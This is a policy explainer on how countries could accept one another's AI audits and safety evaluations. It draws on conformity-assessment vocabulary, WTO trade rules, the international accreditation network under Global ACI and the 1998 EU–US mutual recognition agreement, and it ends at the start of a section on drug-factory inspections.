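# Mutual recognition and accreditation of AI audits and safety evaluations across countries

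## What does it mean to accept another country's assessment?

Governments and buyers often rely on checks made in another country. For example, a laboratory in one country tests a radio, and the authorities in a second country admit the radio based on the laboratory's report, without testing it again. Sometimes they must do so under a mutual recognition agreement, a treaty in which governments promise to accept assessments made by each other's designated assessors. In other cases, they trust the assessors because they are accredited, which means that a national body has examined them and vouched for their competence, and its counterparts abroad have agreed to treat its findings as equal to their own. Both systems developed around physical goods. Whether they could also work for AI assurance (any structured check, by audit, test or certification, that an AI system or its developer meets stated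 requirements) depends a good deal on what "accepting" an assessment involves, because the word covers several different acts.

A company in country A has software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. An auditor in A has examined it, and the company now wants to sell it in country B, where neither the employers nor the regulator knows the auditor.

### The checks and the people who make them

Most of the standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary that the international standards organisations ISO and the IEC publish jointly and last confirmed in 2025. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements, and an organisation that does this is an assessment body.

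Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. A laboratory might run several thousand CVs through the software and find that it shortlists 40% of the men and 34% of the women, a ratio of 0.85. At this point the laboratory has measured the ratio but not judged whether it is acceptable. In an inspection, the inspector examines the thing and determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. An inspector could visit an employer who uses the software and decide whether the recruiters there have a real chance to overrule a ranking. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates how far the requirements, which must be set beforehand, are met. For the CV software, this could mean going through the company's records of how it chose its training data and what it did about complaints.

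Certification comes after such work. An independent third party reviews the findings, decides whether the requirements are met, and, if they are, issues a statement saying so. If the company makes the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Independence here depends on who controls the work, so a consultant whom the company hires and directs is still doing first-party work in ISO/IEC terms.

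Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular activities. It concerns the CV software only indirectly. The body's scope is the list of activities and standards that its accreditation covers. A certifier accredited for information-security audits is not thereby accredited to measure bias in recruitment, so a buyer in B who sees an accreditation logo on the auditor's website would need to check the scope before relying on the logo.

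ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or other legal guarantee of its own. The auditor's certificate has legal effect in country B only if a law, contract or treaty gives it that effect.

### Four things B could accept

Suppose the law in A requires a shortlisting ratio of at least 0.80, and the law in B requires 0.90. (These numbers are invented, but countries do define discrimination differently.) The software's ratio of 0.85 is legal in A but illegal in B.

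If B accepts the test result, its regulator takes 0.85 as a true measurement and does not rerun the CVs. It then compares 0.85 with its own limit and keeps the software out.

A certificate also contains a verdict, which always refers to some requirement. A certificate of conformity with A's law gives B's regulator no reason to believe that the software meets B's law, and in this case the software doesn't. B can use the certificate as it stands only if both countries refer to the same standard or if the assessor in A certified the software against B's law.

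B could instead accept the competence of the assessor. B's regulator would ask the auditor in A to apply B's rules, and would rely on the auditor's verdict. In this case, a competent auditor would refuse the certificate, and B would avoid doing its own assessment without relaxing its limit.

Accepting the foreign rule is the only one of these acts that lets the software in at 0.85. B concludes that A's limit protects applicants well enough, so a product that satisfies A's law also satisfies B's. This is a political decision about how much protection is enough, and technical confidence in the auditor cannot settle it. Much confusion about "recognising" AI audits comes from failing to distinguish trust in foreign auditors from agreement with foreign law.

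### The legal forms, from less trust to more

The least demanding form is usually unilateral acceptance, in which B decides alone which foreign results it will take and on what evidence. The WTO (2017), in a compilation of decisions by its committee on technical barriers to trade, lists this among six approaches to accepting foreign assessments. Under this approach, a government recognises results from foreign bodies whose competence it finds equivalent, whether they show that competence through accreditation abroad or by other means. In a close variant, the government designates particular bodies outside its territory to do its assessments. In both cases, B needs little trust in A's government because B picks the assessors and can drop them. B also decides nearly every question itself, including which bodies are good enough and which rule applies. Unilateral acceptance takes much more trust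 when a country accepts a foreign regulator's entire approval, as small countries sometimes do with medicines.

Under another kind of treaty, assessors in A apply B's rules. A's government designates the assessors, and B agrees to accept their certificates. The European Union has a domestic counterpart, the notified body, which a member state designates to carry out assessments required by EU law. The CV company can then deal with one nearby auditor in its own language, who tests the software once and reports against both countries' rules. B gives up choosing the assessors, but it still decides what the product must achieve and has to keep checking whether A's government supervises them properly.

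A treaty can go further and rely on rules that the parties judge equivalent. The company then needs only one assessment, against A's rules. B must be satisfied that A's law achieves the same goal by different means. That would be hard to show for 0.80 against 0.90 unless something else in A's law, such as an applicant's right to have a person review the decision, made up the difference. After signing, B must also decide whether the two laws are still equivalent each time A amends its own.

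The most trusting form of recognition requires no prior finding of equivalence. It comes from a dispute over Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. German law required liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol. The French product contained less, so the importer, Rewe-Zentral, could not sell it in Germany, as Quimbee's *Rewe-Zentral Aktiengesellschaft v. Bundesmonopolverwaltung fur Branntwein (Cassis de Dijon Case)* recounts. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that the treaty ban on measures equivalent to import quotas covered such a minimum where producers in another member state had lawfully made and marketed the drink. The case gave rise to a presumption that goods lawful in one member state may enter the others, unless the importing state can justify keeping them out on a ground such as public health or consumer protection.

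Under this principle, B would have to admit the CV software unless it could show good cause to refuse, which shifts the burden of proof to B. EU members can accept this because a shared court hears disputes and because they have replaced national rules with common ones for many hazardous products. Two countries without a common court have neither safeguard. The liqueur was also an easier case than recruitment software. The court thought that a label giving the alcohol content would protect drinkers well enough, but a biased ranking harms applicants, who never see the label and didn't choose the product.

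In another approach on the WTO list, the supplier declares that its product conforms and takes responsibility for the claim, so no foreign assessor is involved. This often depends on adequate market surveillance, substantial penalties for false declarations and a workable liability regime, because B relies on enforcement after sale instead of a check beforehand.

### What world trade law requires

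Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires members to ensure, "whenever possible", that they accept the results of assessments in other member countries, even when the foreign procedures differ from their own. The importing country must first be satisfied that the foreign procedure offers an assurance of conformity with the importing country's rules equivalent to that of its own procedure. Article 6 therefore gives the CV company an argument for having its test result accepted in B, but not for having B apply 0.80 as the standard.

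The article also anticipates consultations between the two governments about whether the foreign assessors have "adequate and enduring technical competence". Compliance with international guides, verified for instance through accreditation, "shall be taken into account" as an indication of that competence. Members may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country has designated. Under the remaining paragraphs, members are only "encouraged" to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, and to let foreign assessment bodies take part in their procedures on terms no worse than domestic ones get. Article 2.7 separately covers acceptance of foreign rules, and requires members only to give "positive consideration" to rules that adequately fulfil the importing country's objectives.

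Accreditation bodies tend to describe these provisions more strongly than the wording supports. ILAC, the laboratory accreditation network whose work Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over in January 2026, claims in *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* that Article 6 specifically recognises accreditation as a means of realising positive assurance. The article's text makes accreditation one indication of competence that a regulator has to consider. A regulator in B who considers it and remains unconvinced does not break any rule merely by refusing to accept the assessment. Later WTO documents favour accreditation but still do not require regulators to accept accredited assessors' results. Guidelines for regulators, summarised in ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, note that accreditation gives confidence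 in assessors' work and that international recognition arrangements can support acceptance of their results. A WTO ministerial text "promotes" such arrangements.

Governments that want firm acceptance go beyond Article 6 of the TBT Agreement. The EU and Canada incorporated that article into their trade agreement and added a separate protocol on the mutual acceptance of assessment results, according to the treaty text reproduced in Lewik's *Incorporation of the TBT Agreement*.

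The WTO agreement also has gaps that matter for software. It applies to products, but a CV-ranking tool that employers use over the internet looks at least as much like a service, and a different trade agreement governs services. Government purchasing specifications also fall outside the WTO agreement, so if the customer in B is the civil service, Article 6 does not constrain what its purchasing department demands.

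### Why a regulator might repeat the work

For a second assessment, the CV company must pay another fee and wait more weeks while its engineers explain the same system to different people. It must also open its documentation, and perhaps the model, to another outsider. Much of this burden is the same for a firm with ten customers as for one with ten thousand, so small sellers are the most likely to stay out of B, leaving employers there with fewer products to choose from. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a policy recommendation from a University of Tokyo study group, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn that overlapping controls on AI may impede innovation and cause a loss to society. They propose "interoperability", meaning shared terms and concepts that let national frameworks coexist, and distinguish it from mutual recognition, which requires countries to coordinate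 their procedures. Interoperability would make the auditor's report easier for B's regulator to read, but would not oblige the regulator to accept it.

Still, the regulator in B may have good reasons to insist. Applicants in B have different names, schools and career patterns from those in A, so a ratio measured on A's CVs may not hold for B's. If the auditor was careless, B's regulator will take the blame at home and probably can't punish anyone in A. The software may also have changed since the audit. Ema and colleagues point out that developers regularly retrain AI systems after release and that the same input can then produce a different output, so accuracy in use may differ from accuracy at the time of the audit.

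The WTO agreement lets countries act on such worries, within limits. An assessment procedure may be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence", given the risks if the product fails to conform. Reasonable spot checks are always allowed. When a product's specifications change after assessment, the new assessment must be limited to what is needed to establish whether that confidence still exists. This last provision could be the most important one for software that its developer retrains every month, although the negotiators of the early 1990s almost certainly did not have such software in mind.

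A second assessment is worth doing when it can find something that the first could not. Rerunning A's test on A's data would mostly catch clerical errors and fraud. Running it on CVs from B would show how the system handles them, which nobody has tested yet. B could commission that one test and accept everything else in the file.

### Organisation, product and frontier model

So far the object of the assessment has been the CV software, but much AI auditing examines something else. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, stress that the subject of an audit can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system, and that these kinds of audit complement one another. Ema and colleagues distinguish audits of AI systems and services from audits of the provider's internal controls. In their view, the methods differ so much that an audit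 will disappoint some of the parties unless they agree beforehand on what the auditor will examine.

An audit of the organisation would establish whether the CV company has rules for checking bias, makes someone responsible for them and follows them. The company might well pass with high marks even if its current release has a ratio of 0.85, or 0.60. Other countries can accept the resulting certificate fairly easily, because it can refer to an international management standard without mentioning any country's discrimination law. For the same reason, B's regulator can learn little from it about whether this software is legal in B. The regulator can learn that from an assessment of the product, but only for one version in one use.

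A single procedure can combine both kinds. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for what became the EU AI Act, as Mökander and colleagues describe it, notified bodies would periodically audit the provider's quality management system. These audits would check the organisation as part of a law about products.

The frontier model is a third thing that can be assessed. The CV company may well have built its software on a general-purpose model from a laboratory in another country, one of the few most capable in existence, on which thousands of other products also depend. A safety evaluation tests what that model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing, in order to judge risks such as whether it would help someone break into a computer network. Whether the model would help an attacker and whether the CV software treats women fairly are separate questions, and evidence about one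 is not evidence about the other.

Frontier models also fit the inherited vocabulary less well. An audit or a certificate presupposes a requirement stated in advance, but a test does not. An evaluator can report that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks when no law anywhere sets the percentage at which the model becomes unacceptable. The evaluator also isn't always a third party. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumer and public interests as second parties, meaning parties with a user's interest in the object being assessed. A government institute that tests models on the public's behalf is arguably a second party too, and the glossary has no name for a second party's statement of conformity. Where no requirement exists, B can accept a foreign evaluator's measurement or competence, but there is not yet a verdict for B to recognise.

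## How does the international accreditation network work?

The regulator in country B doesn't know the auditor who examined the CV software in country A, but if the auditor is accredited, the regulator can trace that accreditation upwards. A national accreditation body in A has assessed the auditor, experts from other countries have evaluated that body, and Global ACI has recognised the regional organisation that sent the experts. Each organisation mainly checks the one directly below it, so Global ACI has not examined the software or met the auditor.

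The network depends on an agreement between accreditation bodies, which Global ACI (2026) calls its Multilateral Recognition Arrangement. The usual abbreviation, MRA, is confusing because it also refers to the treaties that governments sign. Accreditation bodies, regional cooperations and stakeholder organisations can join Global ACI, but individual auditors and laboratories can't.

### From Global ACI down to the firm

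Global ACI leaves most evaluations to six regional cooperations. Its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) lists them as AFRAC for Africa, APAC for Asia and the Pacific, ARAC for the Arab countries, EA for Europe, IAAC for the Americas and SADCA for southern Africa. According to IAAC's *International Recognition*, evaluators from other regions examine each cooperation before it is recognised and every four years afterwards. A cooperation gains recognition separately for each activity. IAAC obtained it for testing laboratories and management-system certification in 2006, for inspection in 2012, and for validation and verification only in November 2024.

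A national accreditation body normally joins its region's arrangement and then the global one for the same activities. Under the old laboratory arrangement, a body that could not affiliate with a recognised region could apply to ILAC directly. A signature sheet lists the activities for which a body has joined. Lithuania's sheet, in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026), has seven entries: testing, medical testing, calibration and inspection, dated January 2018, and the certification of persons, management systems and products, dated July 2019. It does not list validation and verification, so the arrangement would not cover a Lithuanian accreditation for that work.

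An accreditation body must meet ISO/IEC 17011, which requires it to be impartial, to have access to expertise in everything it accredits, and to reassess accredited bodies at set intervals. The accreditation body may not offer the services it accredits or provide consultancy to the bodies it assesses. A's accreditation body assesses the auditor against a different standard, which depends on the kind of work the auditor does.

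| Standard | Who must meet it | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Competent staff, suitable and validated methods, traceable calibration of equipment, and an evaluation of measurement uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors with the knowledge to exercise professional judgement, documented methods, and a stated degree of independence from those who make or use the inspected item |
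| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | An initial audit in two stages, yearly surveillance, recertification every three years, and a decision by people who did not carry out the audit |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluation under a defined scheme, a decision by people who did not carry out the evaluation, and control over how clients use the certificate |
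| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | A set process for checking a client's claim, either for plausibility if it concerns future use or for truthfulness if it concerns past events |

A laboratory that measures the software's shortlisting ratio would fall under ISO/IEC 17025. If the CV company claimed its software kept the ratio above 0.80 throughout last year, a body working under ISO/IEC 17029 could verify the claim. All five standards concern how the assessor works. An accredited laboratory must show that its method for measuring bias is valid for the intended use, and it must monitor its results, comparing them with other laboratories' results where possible. But ISO/IEC 17025 does not define bias or supply the method, so in a young field the laboratory and its accreditation body must work out for themselves what counts as valid.

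Some fields have an additional standard for the assessor. For an information-security certificate, for example, the firm must meet ISO/IEC 27001, and its certifier must meet both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 27006, which adds requirements specific to information-security audits. Certificates for AI management follow the same pattern, with ISO/IEC 42001 for the firm and ISO/IEC 42006 for the certifier.

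### Inside a peer evaluation

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under common rules. IAF/ILAC (2025) published the latest edition of these rules in September 2025, but regions may follow the previous edition until March 2027, when the new one becomes mandatory. The rest of this section describes the new edition.

Suppose A's accreditation body applies for recognition in testing and in management-system certification. It must already have handled at least one accreditation case in each activity, whatever the outcome. It completes a detailed self-assessment and, at least three months before the evaluators arrive, gives them its documents, accurately translated if necessary.

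The regional cooperation's management committee picks the team from a register of evaluators from other accreditation bodies. The committee normally starts with one evaluator for each combination of activity and standard, so a body with as many entries as Lithuania's could expect about seven people. The number may go up or down after a risk analysis of factors such as high staff turnover, a sudden jump in accreditations, a pending complaint or poor handling of earlier findings. No evaluator may have worked for or advised the body being evaluated in the previous three years. The team should preferably include no more than two people from any one economy, and in a re-evaluation most members must be new.

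The visit preferably lasts a full week. The evaluators go through the body's management system, interview staff and read a sample of files for every activity. They pay particular attention to how the body chose its assessors for each job. If A's accreditation body had accredited the CV auditor, the evaluators would check whether the assessor it sent knew about measuring bias in recruitment.

The evaluators also watch A's assessors assess a laboratory or a certifier, which the network calls witnessing. In general, they witness at least one assessment under each standard. After a risk analysis, the region may reduce this to half of the activities, as long as it covers every activity within two consecutive evaluations. With evaluations every four years, peer evaluators could therefore go about eight years without watching a particular kind of assessment. The evaluators choose which assessments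 to watch from a list that the accreditation body draws up using the team leader's criteria.

Peer evaluators probably get their best evidence from witnessing assessments, since files can look better than the work behind them. For certification, however, the rules advise them to witness only the assessment at the certifier's office. A peer evaluator might watch A's assessors question the auditor about its procedures, but normally would not follow the auditor to the CV company. The accreditation body is supposed to watch its certifiers at clients' premises, but peer evaluators learn about those visits mostly from the accreditation body's files.

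At the end of the week, the team presents a draft report with a list of findings. For each finding, the accreditation body has to analyse the cause, establish how far the problem extends, correct it and send evidence. The team reviews this response and writes a recommendation. A separate group then reviews the report and the process, and a decision-making group of the arrangement decides without the evaluators or anyone from the evaluated body. The process should take no more than six months from the first evaluation activity to the decision.

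The group can approve the accreditation body for the normal four-year cycle, approve it with conditions such as an earlier re-evaluation, or defer the decision until it has seen further evidence. If the accreditation body accredits fewer than three assessment bodies, the group should consider a follow-up before the four years are over. That could easily apply to a small country starting out, where the evaluators have little work to examine.

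B's regulator can look up the outcome on the list of signatories, but IAF/ILAC keep evaluation reports confidential. The evaluated body may ask the management committee to release its full report to specific interested parties, who must also keep it confidential. A regulator that has doubts about the body and wants to know whether the evaluators found problems therefore needs that body's cooperation.

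Evaluators have an incentive to be lenient, because peers will evaluate their own organisations in turn. Mixed teams, rotation and the separate review group work against this, but without public reports, outsiders can't tell how often evaluators find serious faults or how strictly they insist on corrections.

Evaluators are also fairly scarce. Someone who wants to lead an evaluation must first take part in at least four: one as a trainee, two as a team member and one as a deputy leader. In September 2025, APAC had 222 evaluators, trainees and technical experts, while its members' accreditations numbered 90,690 (APAC, 2026). Evaluators have to judge whether the accreditation bodies granted those accreditations competently, though they do not check each one. When a region adds a new subject, it may use a technical expert supervised by an experienced evaluator until it has authorised its own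 evaluator. An AI specialist could join a team this way without waiting several years to qualify.

### Suspension and withdrawal

An accreditation body can lose its status if it leaves findings uncorrected, evaluators discover a critical failing, someone substantiates a complaint, or it undergoes a change the region cannot accept. The decision-making group can suspend the body for up to six months or withdraw its status, and can limit either measure to particular activities. The body may appeal. During a suspension, it must keep supervising the laboratories and certifiers it has accredited, but the group may forbid it to issue documents that refer to the arrangement. After a withdrawal, it must end the agreements that let its accredited bodies use the combined mark, and it can return only by reapplying from the beginning.

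In one confirmed case, ILAC's executive committee ended the full membership of Cuba's accreditation body, ONARC, on 15 June 2024. *The Global Accreditation Experience Index* (Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke, 2026) cites the article of ILAC's rules that the committee applied but gives no reason for the decision, so the case is not evidence that peer evaluators had found poor work. It also lists suspensions for Belarus, Guatemala and Nepal in 2023, and for Ukraine in 2021 for inspection only, but IAF and ILAC had not yet confirmed this list. The entry for the Kyrgyz Republic runs from 2015 to 2018, which, if correct, is far longer than the six months that the present rules allow for a suspension.

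These cases matter to the CV company because a failure unrelated to its software could hurt it. If A's accreditation body lost its status for certification, foreign buyers might stop trusting the auditor's certificate even though the auditor had done everything correctly. The auditor could apply to an accreditation body in another country, but that would take time.

### One organisation since January 2026

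The network began with laboratories. According to ILAC's *From the Chair*, the first international conference on laboratory accreditation took place in Copenhagen in October 1977. Certification developed separately under the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Accounts differ on when the arrangements started. Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke date the first signing of IAF's arrangement, which then covered ISO 9001 quality management, to 1998. *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, by the American accreditation body ANAB, dates both IAF's and ILAC's arrangements to 2000.

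For the next two decades, a country that wanted recognition for both its laboratories and its certifiers dealt with two organisations, though they increasingly shared meetings, committees and evaluation rules. In 2019, their joint general assembly in Frankfurt voted for a single organisation. According to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the members formally endorsed the new body in Berlin in October 2024, and it registered as an incorporated society in New Zealand that December. It took over on 1 January 2026, with one arrangement for all activities. IAF and ILAC still formally exist, largely to protect their old marks, which accredited bodies may use until about 2029.

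Global ACI had 159 members in October 2025, including 103 accreditation bodies that had just joined as full members. By spring 2026 its members came from 142 countries, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) from UKAS, the British accreditation body. More than 70,000 testing and calibration laboratories hold accreditation, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* from BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

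The merger came close to splitting the network. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, at first stayed out over what it considered conflicts with EU law, and it proposed changes to the constitution in *There is new hope for an agreement on GLOBAC* (2025) (GLOBAC was an early short name for Global ACI). EA's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026) reports that EA, the European cooperation, pressed for guarantees that national law would take precedence over Global ACI's requirements and that Global ACI would not compete in the market. Members were due to vote on a text with both guarantees on 18 June 2026. By late September, DAkkS had joined as a full member and signatory (Global ACI, 2026).

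Germany, a core member, was prepared to stay outside over a conflict with its own law, even though no country has more experience with these arrangements by Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke's measure. The guarantee on national law presumably means that a country could write special accreditation rules into an AI statute and remain in the network, even if those rules differed from every other country's.

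The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, both take part. Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke count ten main activities under the former IAF and ILAC arrangements: testing, calibration, medical testing, inspection, proficiency testing, the production of reference materials, validation and verification, and the certification of products, persons and management systems. In 2025 the United States covered all ten and China nine. On a longer list of 33 items, which includes individual management standards and private certification schemes, the United States covered 22 and China 17.

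These totals are by country. The United States has nine accreditation bodies, and its total includes an activity if any one of them has signed for it. One of the nine, ANAB, states in *International Recognition* that it has signed Global ACI's arrangement and the regional arrangements for the Americas and Asia-Pacific. A foreign regulator with an American certificate still has to find out which body accredited the certifier and whether that body has signed for the activity in question.

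### What a signature does not do

Signatories must recognise certificates and reports from organisations that other signatories have accredited, according to a slide presentation published by ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body. Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, is more precise in *Multilateral/Mutual Recognition Arrangements (MRA)*, which states that its partners treat the reports it endorses as having the same technical validity as their own. But B's regulator is not one of those partners, and nothing in the arrangement obliges it to admit the CV software, so IAAC's slogan, "accredited once, accepted everywhere", is an aspiration.

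According to DAkkS (2026), mutual recognition can result only if a state refers to the arrangement in its law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme refer to it in their contracts. In a letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), Global ACI asks them to include such a reference and provides a model clause, under which results must come from bodies accredited by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". If B put this clause into its rules on recruitment software, the auditor in A could qualify without any treaty between A and B.

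In the EU, Regulation 765/2008 already creates such a duty. It requires national authorities to accept accreditation certificates from any member state whose accreditation body has passed peer evaluation. EA runs these evaluations under the same regulation, and the European Commission and national authorities oversee the process (EA, 2018). French authorities must therefore accept a Polish accreditation, which an agreement between the two countries' accreditation bodies would not by itself require.

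Other regulators rely on accreditation but choose for themselves which accreditation bodies to trust. The *List of Recognized Accreditation Bodies for Non-MRA Countries* from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) sets out which bodies the ministry recognises and the countries where each may assess. "MRA" here refers to treaties between governments. The American bodies A2LA and ANAB, for instance, may assess in China and India. An AI regulator could do the same if it trusted some members of the network more than others.

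### Adding a new subject

A signature also covers only the activities listed with it, and a new kind of certification usually needs its own entry. In May 2026, EA's members agreed to consider four more standards for assessment bodies under the European arrangement, according to EA's *Resolutions of the 60th General Assembly* (2026). One, for certifiers of privacy management, came out in 2025, and another, for certifiers of educational organisations, came out in 2023, about three years before the members agreed to consider it.

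Recognition for a new activity is also delayed because an accreditation body can apply for it only after handling an accreditation in that activity. At least one certifier must therefore seek accreditation without international recognition. The network has already made some progress on AI, since APAC lists AI management systems among its recognised subjects.

Testing is different because APAC has a single entry for all testing under ISO/IEC 17025, as does Lithuania's signature sheet. A laboratory that tested AI models could probably come under that entry once its national accreditation body was willing to accredit the tests. This would be quicker, but the signature would be weaker evidence that the body can judge AI tests, because the peer evaluators might have watched it assess a food laboratory and never looked at how it judges tests of AI. A regulator in B would do better to ask the body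 which experts it had used and which methods they had examined.

### Does the network increase trade?

Accreditation bodies regularly claim that their arrangements remove barriers to trade. This is plausible, since exporters save the cost of a second assessment, but the amount of extra trade is much harder to establish. Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch, among others, have studied the question for ISO 9000 quality certificates. Economists often approach such questions with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then check whether trade rises above the prediction once both countries' accreditation bodies have signed an arrangement.

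A rise in trade after countries sign a mutual recognition arrangement would not prove that signing caused it. Countries that already export a lot have the most reason to join, and a government that builds up an accreditation body is often modernising its ports, customs and product laws at the same time. Comparing the same pair of countries before and after they sign controls for anything that stays constant about the pair, but not for reforms made in the same years.

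Economists have also lacked a good measure of accreditation itself, so Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke built their index to provide one. They give each activity a weight equal to its age divided by the combined age of all activities. They then multiply each weight by the number of years since the country signed for that activity, and add up the results. If there were only two activities, one 20 years old and the other 5, their weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. A country that signed for each activity when it began would score 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, and one that signed for both five years ago would score 5. On the ten main activities in 2025, Germany reached the maximum score of 20.89, while the United States scored 20.26 and China 19.79.

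The index measures how long a country has belonged to the arrangements, not how well its assessors work. Ramkissoon and Harmes-Liedtke note that countries often take time to put an activity fully into practice after signing for it, and report having no data on the delay. They had also not yet adjusted the scores for suspensions. Their paper offers the index as a variable for others to use, but does not estimate any effect on trade.

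Even a convincing estimate for ISO 9000 would be of limited use for AI. Firms mostly get ISO 9000 certificates because customers ask for them, and a customer who trusts the certificate can place an order. The CV company also has to satisfy B's regulator, which the arrangement does not bind.

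## When do governments accept foreign assessments by treaty?

A mutual recognition agreement can oblige a regulator to accept foreign assessments, even if it would rather repeat the work, whereas accreditation imposes no such duty. Some of these agreements have operated for decades, but others have hardly operated at all. *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation*, a study for the OECD by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, treats mutual recognition as one of 11 ways governments can cooperate on regulation and reviews the strengths and weaknesses of its different forms. The EU and the United States got opposite results in different sectors under the same agreement.

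### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Much of the pressure for the agreement came from companies. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, business took the lead in setting up a transatlantic forum that aimed to have products "approved once, and accepted everywhere" in the two markets. The resulting *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has a general framework and six annexes, which cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. The two sides signed it in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect on 1 December.

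Neither side agreed to accept the other's rules, so laboratories test exports against the importing side's requirements. For example, an American laboratory tests radios for the European market against European requirements.

The laboratory applies to NIST, the US standards institute, to join the treaty's list of accepted assessors. The telecommunications annex names NIST and the FCC, the communications regulator, as designating authorities. NIST checks the laboratory against international or European standards for assessors. The United States then proposes it to the European side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. The laboratory stays off the list if the Europeans produce documented evidence against its competence, or ask in writing for 30 more days to examine such evidence. A Joint Committee can then order a check of the laboratory. Each side has one vote on the committee, and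 decisions must be unanimous.

Once the laboratory is listed, European regulators must accept its reports and certificates without assessing the radio further. NIST must keep auditing the laboratory. If the Europeans doubt its work, they must give their reasons in writing, and the laboratory may reply. The two sides then try to agree in committee. If the sectoral committee and the Joint Committee each fail to settle the matter within ten days, the side that complained can have the laboratory suspended, so the American government can't block a suspension simply by withholding its vote.

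Regulators also keep their powers over the products. They can recall or ban a certified radio that turns out to be unsafe, but they must give the other party their reasons within 15 days. No court or agency has authority over the two parties. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2006) calls this arrangement "governance without global government".

### Why radios succeeded and electrical safety failed

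The annexes on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility began with a planned 24-month transition, during which each side had to accept and evaluate test reports from the other's designated bodies and answer the applicant within six weeks. Regulators could therefore see the foreign assessors' work before they had to rely on it. A joint committee of officials from both sectors was to keep interpretations of the rules consistent. When either side changed its rules, the new rules applied under the annex from the day they took effect at home.

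Recognition in these two sectors has lasted. The US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes decisions that add assessment bodies under both annexes. NIST still handles applications from American bodies in both sectors, now under the 2014 EU directives that replaced those in the original text. These records show that the system operates, but not how much time or money it saves manufacturers.

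The electrical-safety annex depended on OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety. OSHA requires most electrical equipment used at work to be approved by a laboratory it has recognised. Under the annex, European authorities would assess European laboratories by OSHA's procedures, and OSHA would rely on the authorities' visits instead of making its own. The laboratories would then get the same status as American ones. OSHA could still object to a laboratory, normally within 120 business days of receiving a complete proposal.

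In January 2003 the Council of the European Union suspended all the EU's obligations under the annex (*Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*, 2003). It said that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising European bodies, and that numerous consultations had failed. In particular, it said the United States had not made it legally possible for OSHA to rely on European on-site assessments.

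That is one party's account, but OSHA's later description of its work helps explain the refusal. In *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), OSHA said that its staff review a laboratory's facilities before recognising it and audit each recognised laboratory on site every year. By statute, OSHA's safety standards must give workers a high degree of protection, and the agency needs substantial evidence to change them. Under the 1998 annex, OSHA would have handed the visits to more than a dozen European ministries and agencies while remaining responsible for American workers.

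The two sides also regulated electrical equipment differently. Most manufacturers could sell low-voltage equipment in the EU by declaring its conformity themselves, so American laboratories had little to gain from European recognition. The EU promised only to treat their test reports like those of its own notified bodies if an authority challenged a product. European laboratories wanted access to the American market, where independent approval was compulsory. The US government therefore probably had little reason to press OSHA, and American laboratories lost little from the EU's suspension in 2003.

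A few years later, the European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations as well. OSHA refused in the 2010 notice. It estimated that policing such declarations would cost about $360 million a year, compared with roughly $1 million for its laboratory programme. It also had no power to recall or ban products. The notice cited a report by market-surveillance authorities around the Baltic, in which 5–10% of the products checked had faults that might seriously endanger consumers. OSHA conceded that the report gave no source data or method. Authorities also tend to check products they already suspect, so the share of faulty products among all those on sale was probably lower.

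OSHA denied that its programme was a trade barrier, since foreign laboratories could apply and several recognised ones had headquarters or facilities abroad. A German laboratory can gain recognition this way, but only by passing OSHA's own examination, which the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary. According to a March 2026 notice, OSHA still recognises each laboratory for particular test standards and sites. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology industries, called for a new EU–US agreement on machinery and electrical equipment.

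The failure could also have delayed the two radio annexes, because the original text allowed them to begin full operation only after a representative number of bodies had won acceptance under the electrical-safety annex. Presumably the European negotiators wanted to prevent the United States from taking the easy sectors and neglecting the hard one. The Joint Committee's second decision amended the transition for both radio sectors and probably loosened this link. The whole agreement also ends if one side terminates an annex and the two sides cannot agree on how to save the rest. This may be one reason the EU suspended its obligations on electrical safety instead of terminating the annex.

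### How drug-factory inspections came back

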